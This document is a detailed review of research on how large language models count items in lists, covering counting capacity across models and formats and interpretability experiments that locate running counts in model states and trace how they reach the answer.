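This test does not cover immediate answers, because no model that answered immediately reached the lengths at which hundred-item errors appear. One immediate-answer model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, did make errors of ten with both digits and words. Its most common mistake was to answer ten too low, in 11 of 49 errors with digits and 14 of 42 with words. Across the seven configurations that followed the new instructions, writing the count in words did not consistently raise or lower the capacity.

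The pattern of errors is regular enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan ran a shortened scan on a reseller that offered access to models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. Every GPT and Grok name they scanned had a capacity of 44 to 46 and matched their record for one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that all of these names used this model.

Models make similar errors when copying. Dai and Fan gave two models a long list and told them to pass it on unchanged to a tool that records text. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied lists of up to 420 items exactly, but dropped 50 to 200 items at a time from longer ones. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items exactly, five times its counting capacity, but wrote up to 475 too many on longer lists. The errors therefore occur even when nobody asks for a number. One reason may be that identical items don't help a model keep track of its place, so it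 cannot easily tell when to stop. The same two models looked up single entries in tables of up to 1,000 rows without a mistake, so length alone does not explain the errors.

### Changing the symbol or the separator

A program that counts list entries would be equally accurate with any symbol or separator. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven combinations of the two. They changed either the separator or the item, for example from "a" to "b", "aa" or a Greek or Chinese character. The table gives some of the capacities. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reasoning on, and the other four did not.

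| Model | a, comma | α, comma | a, space | a, vertical bar | a, section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 45 | 137 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 32 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Section signs cut Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19 and Sonnet 4.6's from 370 to 42, but hardly affected Gemini 3.7 Flash or Haiku 4.5. Replacing the comma with a space lowered capacity in 15 of the 16 models, and in all six open-weight models that Dai and Fan ran on their own hardware. In those six, the space also halved the number of tokens per item, probably because the tokenizer merges a space with the letter after it. The list then has no separate tokens for the separators, which would matter if a model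 kept part of its count in them. Across the 16 models, however, the number of tokens accounted for only about 1% of the variation within a model.

Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity (95% interval 50 to 88%), the choice of item and separator for only 6%, and interactions and noise for the rest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across combinations of item and separator. The percentages depend on which models are compared. Among the six open-weight models, whose capacities are closer together, differences between models accounted for 39% and the choice of item and separator for 30%.

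### Cities, chemicals and phone numbers

The kind of item in a list can also affect how accurately models count it. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. Each list contained only one kind of item, with no repeats, and the items were separated by vertical bars. The gap between a model's accuracy on the kind it counted best and the kind it counted worst was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

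Even if the kind of entry made no difference, noise would produce some gap between the best and worst of six scores. The reported gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists for each kind. With 80 lists, a model with a true accuracy of 50% on every kind would show an average gap of about 14 points. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are no larger than that, so the evidence for an effect of meaning comes mainly from o3 and, less strongly, from Claude.

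Ríos-García and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for the gaps. Naming the separator in the prompt changed little. They also tested whether the models could tell where each entry began and ended by asking them to tag the entries, and every model except o3 tagged better than it counted. When the lists already had tags, the gap was still 41 points for o3 and 25 for Claude, but it shrank to 3 for DeepSeek-V3. Poor recognition of the entries therefore does not explain the gaps for o3 and Claude, which are the largest.

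The control for token count is less convincing. When every kind of list had the same number of tokens, all four gaps exceeded 25 points. But lists with shorter entries then had more of them, which makes counting harder, so the control itself could have widened the gaps. Scrambling the tokens inside each entry, which destroys its meaning but keeps the number of entries the same, also changed accuracy, most in the stronger models.

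### Short lists and round totals

Other studies make the same models look better or worse at counting, depending on the lengths they test. *The Position Curse* tested Qwen3.5 on lists of 5, 10 and 20 letters or words, with three worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy was 78% with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. The perfect score fits the larger scan, in which Dai and Fan found a capacity of 35 for the 9-billion-parameter model, well above the longest list in this test. Although the same model counted these lists correctly, it was right only 16% of the time when asked for an entry by its position from the end of a 20-entry list.

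In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) tested models on lists of 10 to 100 items, in steps of 10. One prompt asks how many times "table" occurs in a string of that word separated by spaces. They also asked models to write a word or letter a given number of times. The instructions came in four versions, which told models to count openly with marks or numbers, allowed counting only "in your mind", forbade counting, or did not mention it.

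Unless told to count openly, none of the models did so systematically or could reliably give the number of items. Commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate, and their wrong answers were usually fairly close. Errors grew with the number of items. Words were easier to count than letters, perhaps because each word was exactly one token, while a tokenizer may merge several letters into one. Lists of one repeated item seemed slightly harder than lists of different ones. The accuracy of Meta's Llama models rose only from about 10% at 3 billion parameters to 24% at 70 billion.

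Llama's low scores are expected given its counting capacity. In Dai and Fan's scan, Llama 3.3 70B has a capacity of 11 when spaces separate the items, and nine of the ten totals in this test are higher than that. The smallest Llama model had an average error of more than 200, although no total exceeded 100. An answer can be at most 100 too low, so the model must sometimes have answered far too high. The larger Llama model also tended to write too many items when asked to produce a list.

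Hou and colleagues used only multiples of ten as totals. When models lose count, they often answer with round numbers, so a guess is more likely to be right in this test than in one that covers every length. Ríos-García and colleagues varied the range of totals in their lists to avoid this problem.

### Items scattered among other text

Every entry in the lists above is a target, so a model could infer the count from the length of the list. Dai and Fan removed this shortcut by mixing the target item with other symbols and varying the number of targets and the length of the list separately. The six open-weight models were then right in only 10 to 48% of cases when they answered immediately, although the number of targets was well within the range each could handle in a uniform list. The lists were still short, so the difficulty does not come from searching through a long text.

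Shan and colleagues tested the harder case of records scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each record gives a score for a city. They compared 12 groups of models, including Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral, with and without written reasoning. In 1,000-token passages, median accuracy without written reasoning was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. The median therefore falls below 50% somewhere between 3 and 10 records. For comparison, Qwen3-8B has a capacity of 25 on Dai and Fan's lists of identical items.

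The models differed widely even with few records. With five records in a 1,000-token passage, immediate answers from Gemma 4 31B were right in all 30 trials, while the GLM model was right in 20% of them. Longer passages reduced accuracy more for some models than for others. When the passage grew to 20,000 tokens, still with five records, accuracy fell from 73% to 17% for Ministral 3 8B, but only from 37% to 33% for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Gemma 4 26B, which can count 83 identical items in an unbroken list, was right 43% of the time on these longer passages.

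## The running count kept at each item

Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model counts while it reads the list or only when it reaches the answer position. Hasani and colleagues looked for the count inside two models, Qwen2.5 7B and a Llama 3 model of about the same size, using their lists of one to nine fruits with the question either before or after the list. Both models answer most of these prompts correctly, so the experiments show how counting works at lengths where it usually succeeds. The figures are for Qwen2.5 unless Llama 3 is named.

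### Erasing parts of the prompt

In tests with the question after the list, Hasani and colleagues set the states of all the list's tokens to zero, and the probability of the correct number fell by 0.73 on average. Doing the same to the question's tokens lowered it by 0.03, and almost all of that drop came from lists of eight items. They also replaced the list's states with those from a list of another length. The answer often changed to the other list's count, with a causal influence of 0.61, where 1 is a complete switch. Replacing the question's states had almost no effect (0.02).

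These results fit both ways of counting, because a model that gathers the items at the answer position needs the list too. Erasing single items is more informative. Erasing the last item's state lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.95, more than erasing any other item's state did. If the answer position simply added up equal items, erasing any one of them should have the same effect.

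The sizes of these drops are hard to interpret, though. Erasing one item did more damage than erasing the whole list, and for lists of one or two items, erasing the whole list hardly changed the answer. Hasani and colleagues explain neither result. Erasing sets a state to all zeros, which never occurs in normal use, so the network's response may reveal little about how it counts.

### Reading the number held in a single state

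CountScope copies a token's state from one text into another. Hasani and colleagues run the model on a list, such as nine apples, and save the state of one token, say the seventh apple, after every layer. They then run the model on a short second text that contains a placeholder token and a question about how many there are. At each layer, they overwrite the placeholder's state with the saved state from the same layer. The model processes the rest of the second text as usual, so the answer position can get information about the apples only from the placeholder. They then record the probability the model gives each number as the answer.

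For the seventh apple, the model answered 7 with a probability of 0.94. The second text has a single placeholder, so a model that only added up items at the answer position should answer 1. The table gives the probability that the decoded number matches an item's place in the list, first for the item itself and then for the comma just before it.

| Place in the list | Item, identical fruits | Item, different fruits | Comma before it, identical fruits | Comma before it, different fruits |
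|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In lists of identical fruits, the running count can be decoded from every item, though slightly less clearly at the eighth and ninth. When every fruit is different, this holds only for the first three items, and from the fifth item on, the most likely decoded number is always 5. Hasani and colleagues describe the result for different fruits as slightly weaker, but this understates the gap, since the correct number is decoded from the seventh item less often than a random guess among nine numbers would be right.

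Qwen2.5 nevertheless gave the correct total for every list of different fruits, and the commas probably explain how. Except for the first comma, which gives 1, each comma gives the number of the item after it. The third comma gives 4, for example, and the comma before the ninth fruit gives 9 with a probability of 0.90 even when all the fruits differ. This may be because a comma in a list signals that another item is coming, and a finished list has one more item than it has commas.

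The running count also appears outside lists. Hasani and colleagues put a repeated word into short notes such as "Keyword: apple. Repeat: apple. Confirm: apple." For each occurrence, CountScope assigned an average probability of 0.81 to the right number and 0.02 to each wrong one.

A number that CountScope can read need not be one that the model uses when it answers a question about the original list.

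### Counting on from a transplanted number

To test whether each item builds on the one before it, Hasani and colleagues copied states from one list into the start of another. Suppose the first list has six apples and the second has five. They copy the states of the last two apples in the first list over those of the first two apples in the second, and the network computes all later tokens from there. If each apple adds one to the previous count, the states change as follows.

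| Apple in the five-item list | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count without the transplant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Count after the transplant | 5 (copied) | 6 (copied) | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The answer position tends to pick up the largest count among the items, so it should then produce 9. In general, the predicted answer is the sum of the two lists' lengths minus the number of copied items k, here 6 + 5 − 2 = 9. A model that added up the apples at the end should still answer 5. If each apple got its number from its place in the text, the third to fifth apples would keep the numbers 3 to 5, and 9 would not appear anywhere.

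CountScope confirmed that the first item after the transplant carried the next number, 7 in this example. The table gives the transplant's causal influence on the model's final answer, with the probability of the predicted number in brackets.

| Items copied (k) | Qwen2.5, question first | Llama 3, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 (0.00) | 0.33 (0.03) | 0.11 (0.16) | 0.22 (0.01) |
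| 2 | 0.91 (0.82) | 0.78 (0.70) | 0.17 (0.10) | 0.21 (0.00) |
| 3 | 0.72 (1.00) | 0.67 (0.86) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.15 (0.12) |

When the question comes first and Hasani and colleagues copy two or three items, both models usually count on from the transplanted number. For Qwen2.5 with three copied items, the score of 0.72 understates the effect. The predicted number had a probability of 1.00 and the old answer 0.28. These add up to more than 1, so the two must sometimes have been the same number. This happens when the first list has exactly three items, because the transplant then replaces the counts 1, 2 and 3 with the same counts.

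When the question comes last, the transplant still disturbs the answer but rarely produces the predicted number. In Llama 3 with two copied items, both the predicted number and the old answer had a probability of about zero. Part of the difference between the two orders may come from the models' confidence. One condition patched only the commas between copied items, so with a single copied item it replaced nothing. In that case, Qwen2.5 gave the old answer a probability of 1.00 with the question first but only 0.40 with the question last, which leaves less room for a high score. The 0.40 is also hard to reconcile with the erasing experiments, which used the same order and found drops of 0.95.

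Even allowing for this, the clear evidence for a running count that updates from item to item comes from cases where the model is told to count before it reads the list. When the question comes after the list, the erasing experiments suggest that the list holds a count anyway, but the transplant experiments give little support for this.

Hasani and colleagues call the counter memoryless, meaning that each update depends only on the most recent count. The results of transplanting a single item don't fit this description. When the question came first, the predicted number almost never appeared, and the score reflects only the loss of the old answer. Updating the count at an item apparently requires more than one earlier state.

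Dai and Fan found the same in larger models and on longer lists. They copied the states of the last few items of one list over those of the last items of another, from layer 8 upwards, then appended more items that neither run had contained. If the first list has 20 items, the second has 12 and they append five, a model that counts on from the copied states should answer 25, and one that counts the items in the text should answer 17. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, copying the states of one, two or four items had no effect. With eight, the model gave exactly the predicted number in 10 of 13 new cases and came within one of it in 12. Gemma 4 26B needed twelve items and was exact in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b was exact in 7 of 18. Writing a list's own states back into it changed nothing. The count therefore seems to be carried forward by the states of several recent items, and a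 single state is not enough to transfer it.

### Separate counters for separate fruits

Hasani and colleagues found that CountScope gives a separate count for each group in a list. For a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, it gives 2 for the last apple, 3 for the last orange and 4 for the last peach, where a single counter would reach 9. Across 500 such lists, the count for the fruit's own group was far more probable than the total.

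The counter for a fruit can also reset. If two apples are followed by three oranges and then four more apples, the count at the last apple is 4, not 6. If just one different fruit interrupts the apples, the count continues. Hasani and colleagues do not report how long an interruption must be to reset the counter.

If the counter resets, no single item in that list holds 6, the correct answer to "How many apples?" To answer correctly, the model would have to add the 2 from the first group to the 4 from the second, or count the apples again at the answer position.

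The separate counters are also hard to reconcile with the results for lists in which every fruit is different. If the model kept one counter per fruit, each fruit would give 1, since it occurs only once. But the second and third fruits give 2 and 3 with a probability of 1.00. Either an item's state holds more than one tally, or the model counts entries in some lists and members of a group in others, depending on the pattern. Hasani and colleagues do not discuss the conflict.

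### How much the commas matter

In long or varied lists, the count can be decoded more accurately from the commas than from the fruits, so Hasani and colleagues tested whether the model needs the commas. They copied the state of the first comma over every later comma, which removes the count from the commas and leaves the fruits in place. With identical fruits, the probability of the correct number fell by 0.26 in lists of three, 0.54 in lists of four, 0.83 in lists of five and at least 0.97 in longer lists. With different fruits, it fell by 0.52, 0.53, 0.88 and 1.00 for the same lengths. The paper reports average drops of 0.75 for identical fruits and 0.97 for different fruits, but its figures by length average 0.80 and 0.85, so it is unclear whether commas matter more when the fruits differ.

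Hasani and colleagues conclude that the answer follows the overwritten commas. The drops show that the patch ruins the count, but showing that the answer follows the commas would also require reporting which number the model gave instead. The later layers also don't normally receive a row of identical first commas.

In the transplants with two copied items and the question first, Hasani and colleagues also copied the fruits and the comma between them separately. In Qwen2.5, copying only the fruits had a causal influence of 0.78, and copying only the comma had one of 0.24. In Llama 3, the two influences were about the same, at 0.42 and 0.45. Qwen2.5 therefore seems to carry the count mainly in the fruits when they are identical, while Llama 3 depends more on the commas than Qwen2.5 does.

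Accuracy on altered lists supports the same conclusion. With the question last and no separators, Qwen2.5 counted identical fruits correctly 97% of the time, slightly more often than with commas, while Llama 3 fell from 94% to 19%. Doubling some of the commas hurt Qwen2.5 more, lowering its accuracy to 8% and Llama 3's to 56%. These scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each is probably based on only 36 prompts, but the gaps are too large to be noise. Qwen2.5 can count without commas, but irregular ones make it miscount, so it evidently doesn't ignore commas when they are present.

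### Shifting the count by adding a vector

The states of the third apple and the third pear have something in common that the sixth apple lacks. In the later layers of Qwen2.5, items at the same place in lists of different fruits have more similar states than items at different places. Hasani and colleagues tried to isolate this common part. For each place in the list, they averaged the states over all the fruits and called the difference between two averages a position-difference vector. To make the third apple behave like the sixth, they changed its state h to

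h + (average state at place 6) − (average state at place 3)

in layers 21 to 26 of the model's 28. The number that the model gave then shifted towards the intended one. The causal influence was 0.69 for a shift of one place, 0.66 for two, 0.85 for three and 0.60 for four.

Vectors computed from fruits also worked on lists of animals, where the average causal influence was 0.72 and the model gave the intended number 68% of the time. The part of the state that encodes the number is therefore largely independent of what the model is counting.

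Difference vectors worked better than the probe directions that Shan and colleagues tried at scattered records. A probe direction only has to predict the count, while a difference between averages includes everything that changes from one place to the next, including position in the text. This makes the difference vector more powerful but less specific to the count.

### A count or a place in the text

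In a list of identical items, the count rises with position in the text. The seventh apple is also the seventh entry and stands two tokens after the sixth. A state that encoded only position would produce the same high scores for identical fruits in CountScope, and a vector that moved an item from third place to sixth would shift the answer just as well. Shan and colleagues point out the same problem for the counts they decoded from a model's written reasoning, where each occurrence adds two tokens, so the running index grows with the length of the text.

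Several results suggest that the count at each item does not depend only on its position in the text. In the transplant experiment, the third to fifth apples stay where they are, but their counts change from 3, 4 and 5 to 7, 8 and 9. In the short notes, the repeated words are about four tokens apart instead of two, and CountScope still numbers them correctly. The count at the last of four peaches is 4 even when it is the ninth fruit in the list.

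Dai and Fan ran a more direct control in gpt-oss-20b. They transplanted the last items of one list into another with the same number of items, using padding to put the items at different places in the text. The answer did not change in any of 8 cases. However, transplants worked better when extra padding brought the two lists to similar places. The model may use nearby positions to find the recent items even if the number itself doesn't depend on them.

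These experiments do not show whether the states number all the entries of a list or count only the items that the question asks about. The two numbers differ in the mixed sequences of Dai and Fan, in which k of the L entries are targets. For each of six models, Dai and Fan fitted one linear formula for k and another for L. On these sequences, the formula for k reached an R² of 0.70 to 0.99, and the formula for L reached 0.37 to 1.00.

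The two formulas use nearly orthogonal directions in the state, so a change along one hardly affects the other. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle, ranged from 0.01 to 0.42 across the six models. At 0.42, the angle is about 65 degrees, so the directions are less separate in some models than in others. But the count of targets is not just another measure of length, because a single quantity could not produce two nearly independent directions.

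A formula fitted on lists of identical items failed on the mixed sequences, as one would expect if it draws on both the count and the length. Suppose it adds half the count to half the length. On a list of 12 identical items it gives ½ · 12 + ½ · 12 = 12, which is correct. On a list of 12 entries with 4 targets it gives ½ · 4 + ½ · 12 = 8, which is twice the right answer. Count and length are equal in lists of identical items, so a high score on them is little evidence of which quantity a probe has found. The same applies to the position-difference vectors, which Hasani and colleagues calculated from places in a list and not from counts of a target among distractors.

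The count that Dai and Fan recovered from mixed sequences is also only approximate. Their formula was exactly right in 19 to 29% of trials and within one of the right number in 43 to 86%. It was within one more often than the model's own answer in four of the six models, but exactly right more often in only three. They don't say which token they took these readings from. If it was the answer position, as in their main readings, the model could have worked out the count after the list instead of keeping it at each item. A stronger test would apply CountScope to the items themselves in sequences where k and L vary independently.

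Lists of at most nine items are also short by current standards. In *The Position Curse*, newer models of similar size made hardly any errors on lists of up to 20. Hasani and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly with one-digit answers, so their experiments do not reach the lengths at which larger models fail. When they copied only the lower layers into CountScope, small counts became readable before large ones, which suggests that longer lists might behave differently.

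Dai and Fan extend part of these findings to six models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In all six, a linear formula could predict the running count from the states of the items at each of the four depths tested, with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99 on counts left out of the fit. Those lists were uniform, so the formula may again have relied on the length. The transplants of eight to twelve items are better evidence, since they changed the models' answers, but Dai and Fan report them for only three of the six models, and in two of those the answer exactly matched the prediction in fewer than half of the cases.

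## How the count gets from the items to the answer

In short lists, the states at the items hold a running count, but the model computes its answer from the state at the answer position, so attention heads have to carry the information there. Hasani and colleagues studied this step on lists of up to nine fruits, Shan and colleagues on records scattered through long passages, and Dai and Fan on much longer unbroken lists. In all their experiments, the model answered immediately, and the information started at the items and ended up at the answer position late in the network. Their findings differ on whether the answer position receives a finished total or evidence from every item that it still has to add up.

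### The largest count in the list

If the answer position simply copied the count at the last item, replacing that item's state should always change the answer to the new state's count. Hasani and colleagues tested this by copying the states of the last one, two or three items of a source list over the last items of a target list. The answer tended to follow the copied items only when they came from the longer list. When they came from a shorter one, it tended towards the highest count among the items left in place. For k copied items, the rule is

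answer = max(N_source, N_target − k)

The table works through two swaps with k = 2.

| Swap | Counts at the items afterwards | Largest count | Count at the last item | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two of 8 into a list of 5 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Last two of 3 into a list of 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Only the second swap can distinguish the largest count from the last count, and swaps of this kind gave weaker results. The scores measure causal influence, where 1 means the answer switched completely to the predicted one.

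| Source list | Items copied | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the target | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Shorter than the target | 2 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Longer than the target | 1 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Longer than the target | 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

When the question comes last, the scores are too low to support the rule. Qwen2.5 was again less sure of its answers in that order, but a complete switch would still have scored about 0.69, and Qwen2.5's score for one copied item was 0.09.

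The published figures are also inconsistent. A breakdown by model gives Qwen2.5 a score of 0.95 for two copied items with the question first, which cannot be an average of 0.49 and 0.80. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in every version of the figures it is much stronger when the question comes first.

Hasani and colleagues don't identify the heads that would pick out the largest count. A single head could do this approximately if its attention scores rose with the count. If the score rose by 3 with each item, softmax would put 95% of the weight on the item with the largest count, and the head would mostly copy that item's count.

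The rule must also depend on the question, because a list has only one largest count, but Qwen2.5 could answer two different questions about mixed lists with repeated fruits. When the question came last, the model was right 88% of the time about one named fruit and 92% of the time about the total. The model might compare the counts at the apples for one question and the counts at the commas for the other. Neither comparison would be enough when a fruit's counter resets partway through the list, because no single item then holds that fruit's total.

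### Gathering records from a long passage

Shan and colleagues looked for heads that collect items at the answer position. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B passages of about 10,000 tokens containing up to ten records, each a sentence giving a city's score in an audit. They supplied the start of the reply, "Total:", so that the colon was the answer position. For each head they calculated a broad retrieval score:

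B = M · exp(H) / N,  with H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

M is the share of the head's attention at the answer position that falls on the N records together, and pⱼ is the part of that share on record j. The term exp(H) acts as an effective number of records, equal to 10 if the head divides its attention equally among ten records and 2 if it divides it equally between two. With ten records, a head that puts 60% of its attention on them scores 0.6 if it spreads that 60% evenly over all ten, but 0.12 if it splits it equally between only two.

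By this measure, the 32 highest-scoring of Qwen's 1,152 heads covered about 80% of the records, as did the top six of the 56 Gemma heads whose attention reaches the whole text. Most of these heads were in layers 22 to 29 of Qwen's 36 and layers 30 to 36 of Gemma's 42. Shan and colleagues propose that the count forms at the records in early layers, these heads then gather it, and the state at the answer position holds the result. They call these stages form, retrieve and consolidate.

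Researchers tested the first stage by replacing the records with ordinary text of the same length, then copying the records' original states back at one layer. They measured the error in the model's expected answer as a percentage of the true count. Copying the states back at layer 1 reduced the error by about 50 percentage points. The benefit fell below 5 points after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, so later layers depended little on the records.

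This shows that the answer depends on the records' early states, but not that those states contain a count. After a single layer, a record's state encodes little more than its words. A linear probe can predict the running index from the last token of each record, with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. But copying back only those last tokens changed the error by less than 1.5 points. If the model read its answer from the index at the last record, this should have repaired at least some of the damage.

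The models also form the index without being told in advance that they will have to count. Shan and colleagues deleted the two sentences that introduce the counting task at the start of the prompt, leaving only the question after the passage. The average states for the first to the tenth record kept almost the same arrangement. The models therefore seem to number similar records by default, whether or not they use the numbers later.

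The evidence for the retrieval stage is stronger. On prompts with one to five records, Shan and colleagues switched off the selected heads at the answer position only. Qwen's answer changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% when they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers. Gemma's changed by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. Among prompts that Qwen had answered correctly, removing the selected heads made 67.5% wrong, while removing random heads made 8.8% wrong. For Gemma, the figures were 33.3% and 12.5%, so it usually still answered correctly without the selected heads on these short counts. The researchers measured only the size of the change, not its direction. A fall in the answer would have better supported the idea that items were lost.

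For the last stage, they replaced the whole state at the answer position with the state from a prompt with a different count. When they did this at the final layer, the answer matched the other prompt's count in 23 of 24 cases in Qwen and all 26 in Gemma. This is nearly inevitable because the model computes its next token from that state. The result confirms that the patching works but gives little evidence about how the count reached the answer position.

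A combined experiment gives better evidence that the stages are connected. Shan and colleagues first restored the records' states in a corrupted passage, at layer 9 of Qwen and layer 10 of Gemma. They then removed three directions associated with the count, either from the output of a few gathering heads or from the answer position's state. As a control, they removed a component of the same size unrelated to the count. Compared with the control, removal at the heads raised the error by 12.6 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Gemma, and removal at the answer position raised it by 53.9 and 52.0. Removing the count from the heads mattered less when they also removed it from the answer position, as expected if the heads act through that position. The count may also reach the answer position by other routes, since removal at the heads had a much smaller effect, but this test used only seven heads in Qwen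 and two in Gemma.

### Moving the count in larger models

Dai and Fan gave their six open-weight models lists of identical items. They shifted the count at every item from some point in the list onwards, rather than replacing the last item. In the state at the item with running count i, they replaced the part that varies with the count with the same part from the item with count i + δ, where δ ran from −8 to +8. If the count used at the answer position comes from these states, the answer should move by δ. As controls, they made a shift of the same size in a random direction and a shift at the final token only.

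The answer moved with the shift in three models. In Gemma 4 26B, it moved by 0.52 items for each item of shift at layer 14 of 30, so a shift of four changed the answer by about two. The figure was 0.43 for gpt-oss-20b at layer 11 of 24 and 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b at layer 17 of 36. The random direction had no effect in gpt-oss-120b and a negative effect in the other two models. Shifting the count at layer 17 of gpt-oss-20b also moved the answer, by 0.34 items per item of shift, but the random direction moved it by 0.20 at that layer, so this result is less specific to the count.

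Dai and Fan's edit hardly changed the answer in Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.6-35B or Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. They tried only four layers in each model, so they may have missed the layers where these models read the count. The count may also reach the answer by a route that the edit doesn't affect.

When the last few items were transplanted, the same three models continued counting from the copied states, though only gpt-oss-20b usually matched the prediction exactly. Dai and Fan used a separate set of lists to choose the number of items and the layers, so they didn't inflate the scores by picking the best setting afterwards.

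In another test, the copied states came from the middle of the source list instead of its end. The models then tended to continue counting from the count at those middle items, and Gemma did so in 37 of 45 cases. This is good evidence that the copied states contain a number, and that the answer doesn't just follow the full length of the source list.

Gemma's answer was exact in all nine cases where the copied count was no higher than the count at the same place in its own list, and off by one to several items in the rest. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, copying from a longer list worked better. Gemma may keep some information about position in the text, which would limit how far a copied count can shift its answer and explain why padding helped.

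The layers at which each intervention works suggest an order of events.

| Model (layers) | Latest starting layer for a working transplant | Tested layers where shifting all items moves the answer | First layer where the answer position's state fixes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (24) | 8 | 11, 17 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 26B (30) | 8 or 9 | 14 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b (36) | 8 or 9 | 17 | 20 |

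New items apparently pick up the running count within the first eight or nine layers, since transplants that start later don't carry it forward. In the middle layers, the answer position then reads the count from the items. In the last column, "fixes" means that copying the whole state from another prompt transfers that prompt's answer at least 80% of the time.

The recent states can also carry other running results. Dai and Fan gave Gemma 4 26B short histories in which named objects swap places, and applied the same transplant to the text of the last swap. That text was identical in both histories, but an earlier swap differed, so the objects ended up in different places. Gemma gave the locations from the other history in 28 to 59% of the relevant questions, compared with 13 to 39% when the researchers wrote Gemma's own states back. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the transplant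 moves a general summary of what has happened so far, of which a count is one example.

### A general channel for writing numbers

Dai and Fan found that, at the answer position, a probe's count direction accounts for only 3 to 9% of the squared distance between two states with different counts. When they copied everything except this direction from another prompt's final-layer state, the answer still changed to that prompt's number, but copying only the direction never had this effect.

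Dai and Fan then looked for the part of the state that does determine the answer. The unembedding matrix has one vector for each token. They split each state into the part that lies in the space spanned by the number tokens' vectors and the remainder. In five of the six models, copying only the number-token part from another prompt made the model give the first token of that prompt's answer every time. Copying the remainder never did, though it contained 74 to 99% of the squared difference between the two states. Removing the number-token part changed the model's own answer in at least 14 of 20 prompts in every model, while removing the probe's direction never changed it.

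Gemma 4 26B was the exception. Copying this part put the right digit ahead of the other digits, but Gemma printed a token that wasn't a digit.

These results are not very surprising, because the model scores number tokens by comparing the state with these same vectors, so changing that part of the state has to change their scores. To test whether the channel is specific to counting, Dai and Fan repeated the tests while the models copied a number from the prompt or looked up a number under a given name, and got the same results at the last layer. The channel also fills late for all three tasks. In Llama 3.3 70B, the answer position's state determines the answer from layer 68 of 80 for counting and copying, and from layer 65 for looking up. In Muse Glimmer 30B, it does so from layers 49, 43 and 39 of 52, respectively.

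The channel is therefore a general way of outputting numbers, and any processing specific to counting happens before it. In gpt-oss-120b, copying the answer position's state at layers 20 to 26 could already transfer the answer, but copying only the number-token part of that state transferred almost nothing. From layer 27, the number-token part carried the answer. The model apparently computed the result in one form and then converted it into the form it uses to output numbers.

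The printed form also does not behave like a number line. Dai and Fan moved the final state gradually from one count's state to another's. The answer usually jumped straight from one number to the other about halfway, whereas it should have passed through the numbers in between if the state encoded a quantity. In the 79 pairs with a number token between the two answers, an in-between number more than two away from both became the top answer only once, and an immediate neighbour of the starting number did so briefly in six pairs.

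### A finished total or a fresh sum

The swaps and transplants show that the answer can follow a number stored at the last items. The heads that spread their attention over scattered records suggest that the model works out a sum at the answer position. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because broad attention alone doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms. A head looking for the largest stored count also has to compare many items. The mechanisms differ in whether the head brings back one item's number or some evidence from each item.

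For scattered records, two results are evidence against a finished total. Restoring the last token of every record did not repair the answer, and pushing the state of the last record along a count direction did not reliably move it. Shan and colleagues don't report swapping the last record's state for one from a passage with more records, which would test the largest-count rule directly, or removing a single record in the middle, which should lower the answer by one if the model sums the records.

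The format of the text plausibly explains the difference. In an unbroken list, items are one or two tokens apart, and a head can update a running count from the eight to twelve most recent items. In a 10,000-token passage with ten records, neighbouring records are about a thousand tokens apart on average, with unrelated text between them. A running index can still be read there, but only imprecisely. A classifier that assigned each record's state to the nearest average got the index right only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. Gathering the records after reading the question avoids relying on such an index, but gives unreliable answers beyond a few records.

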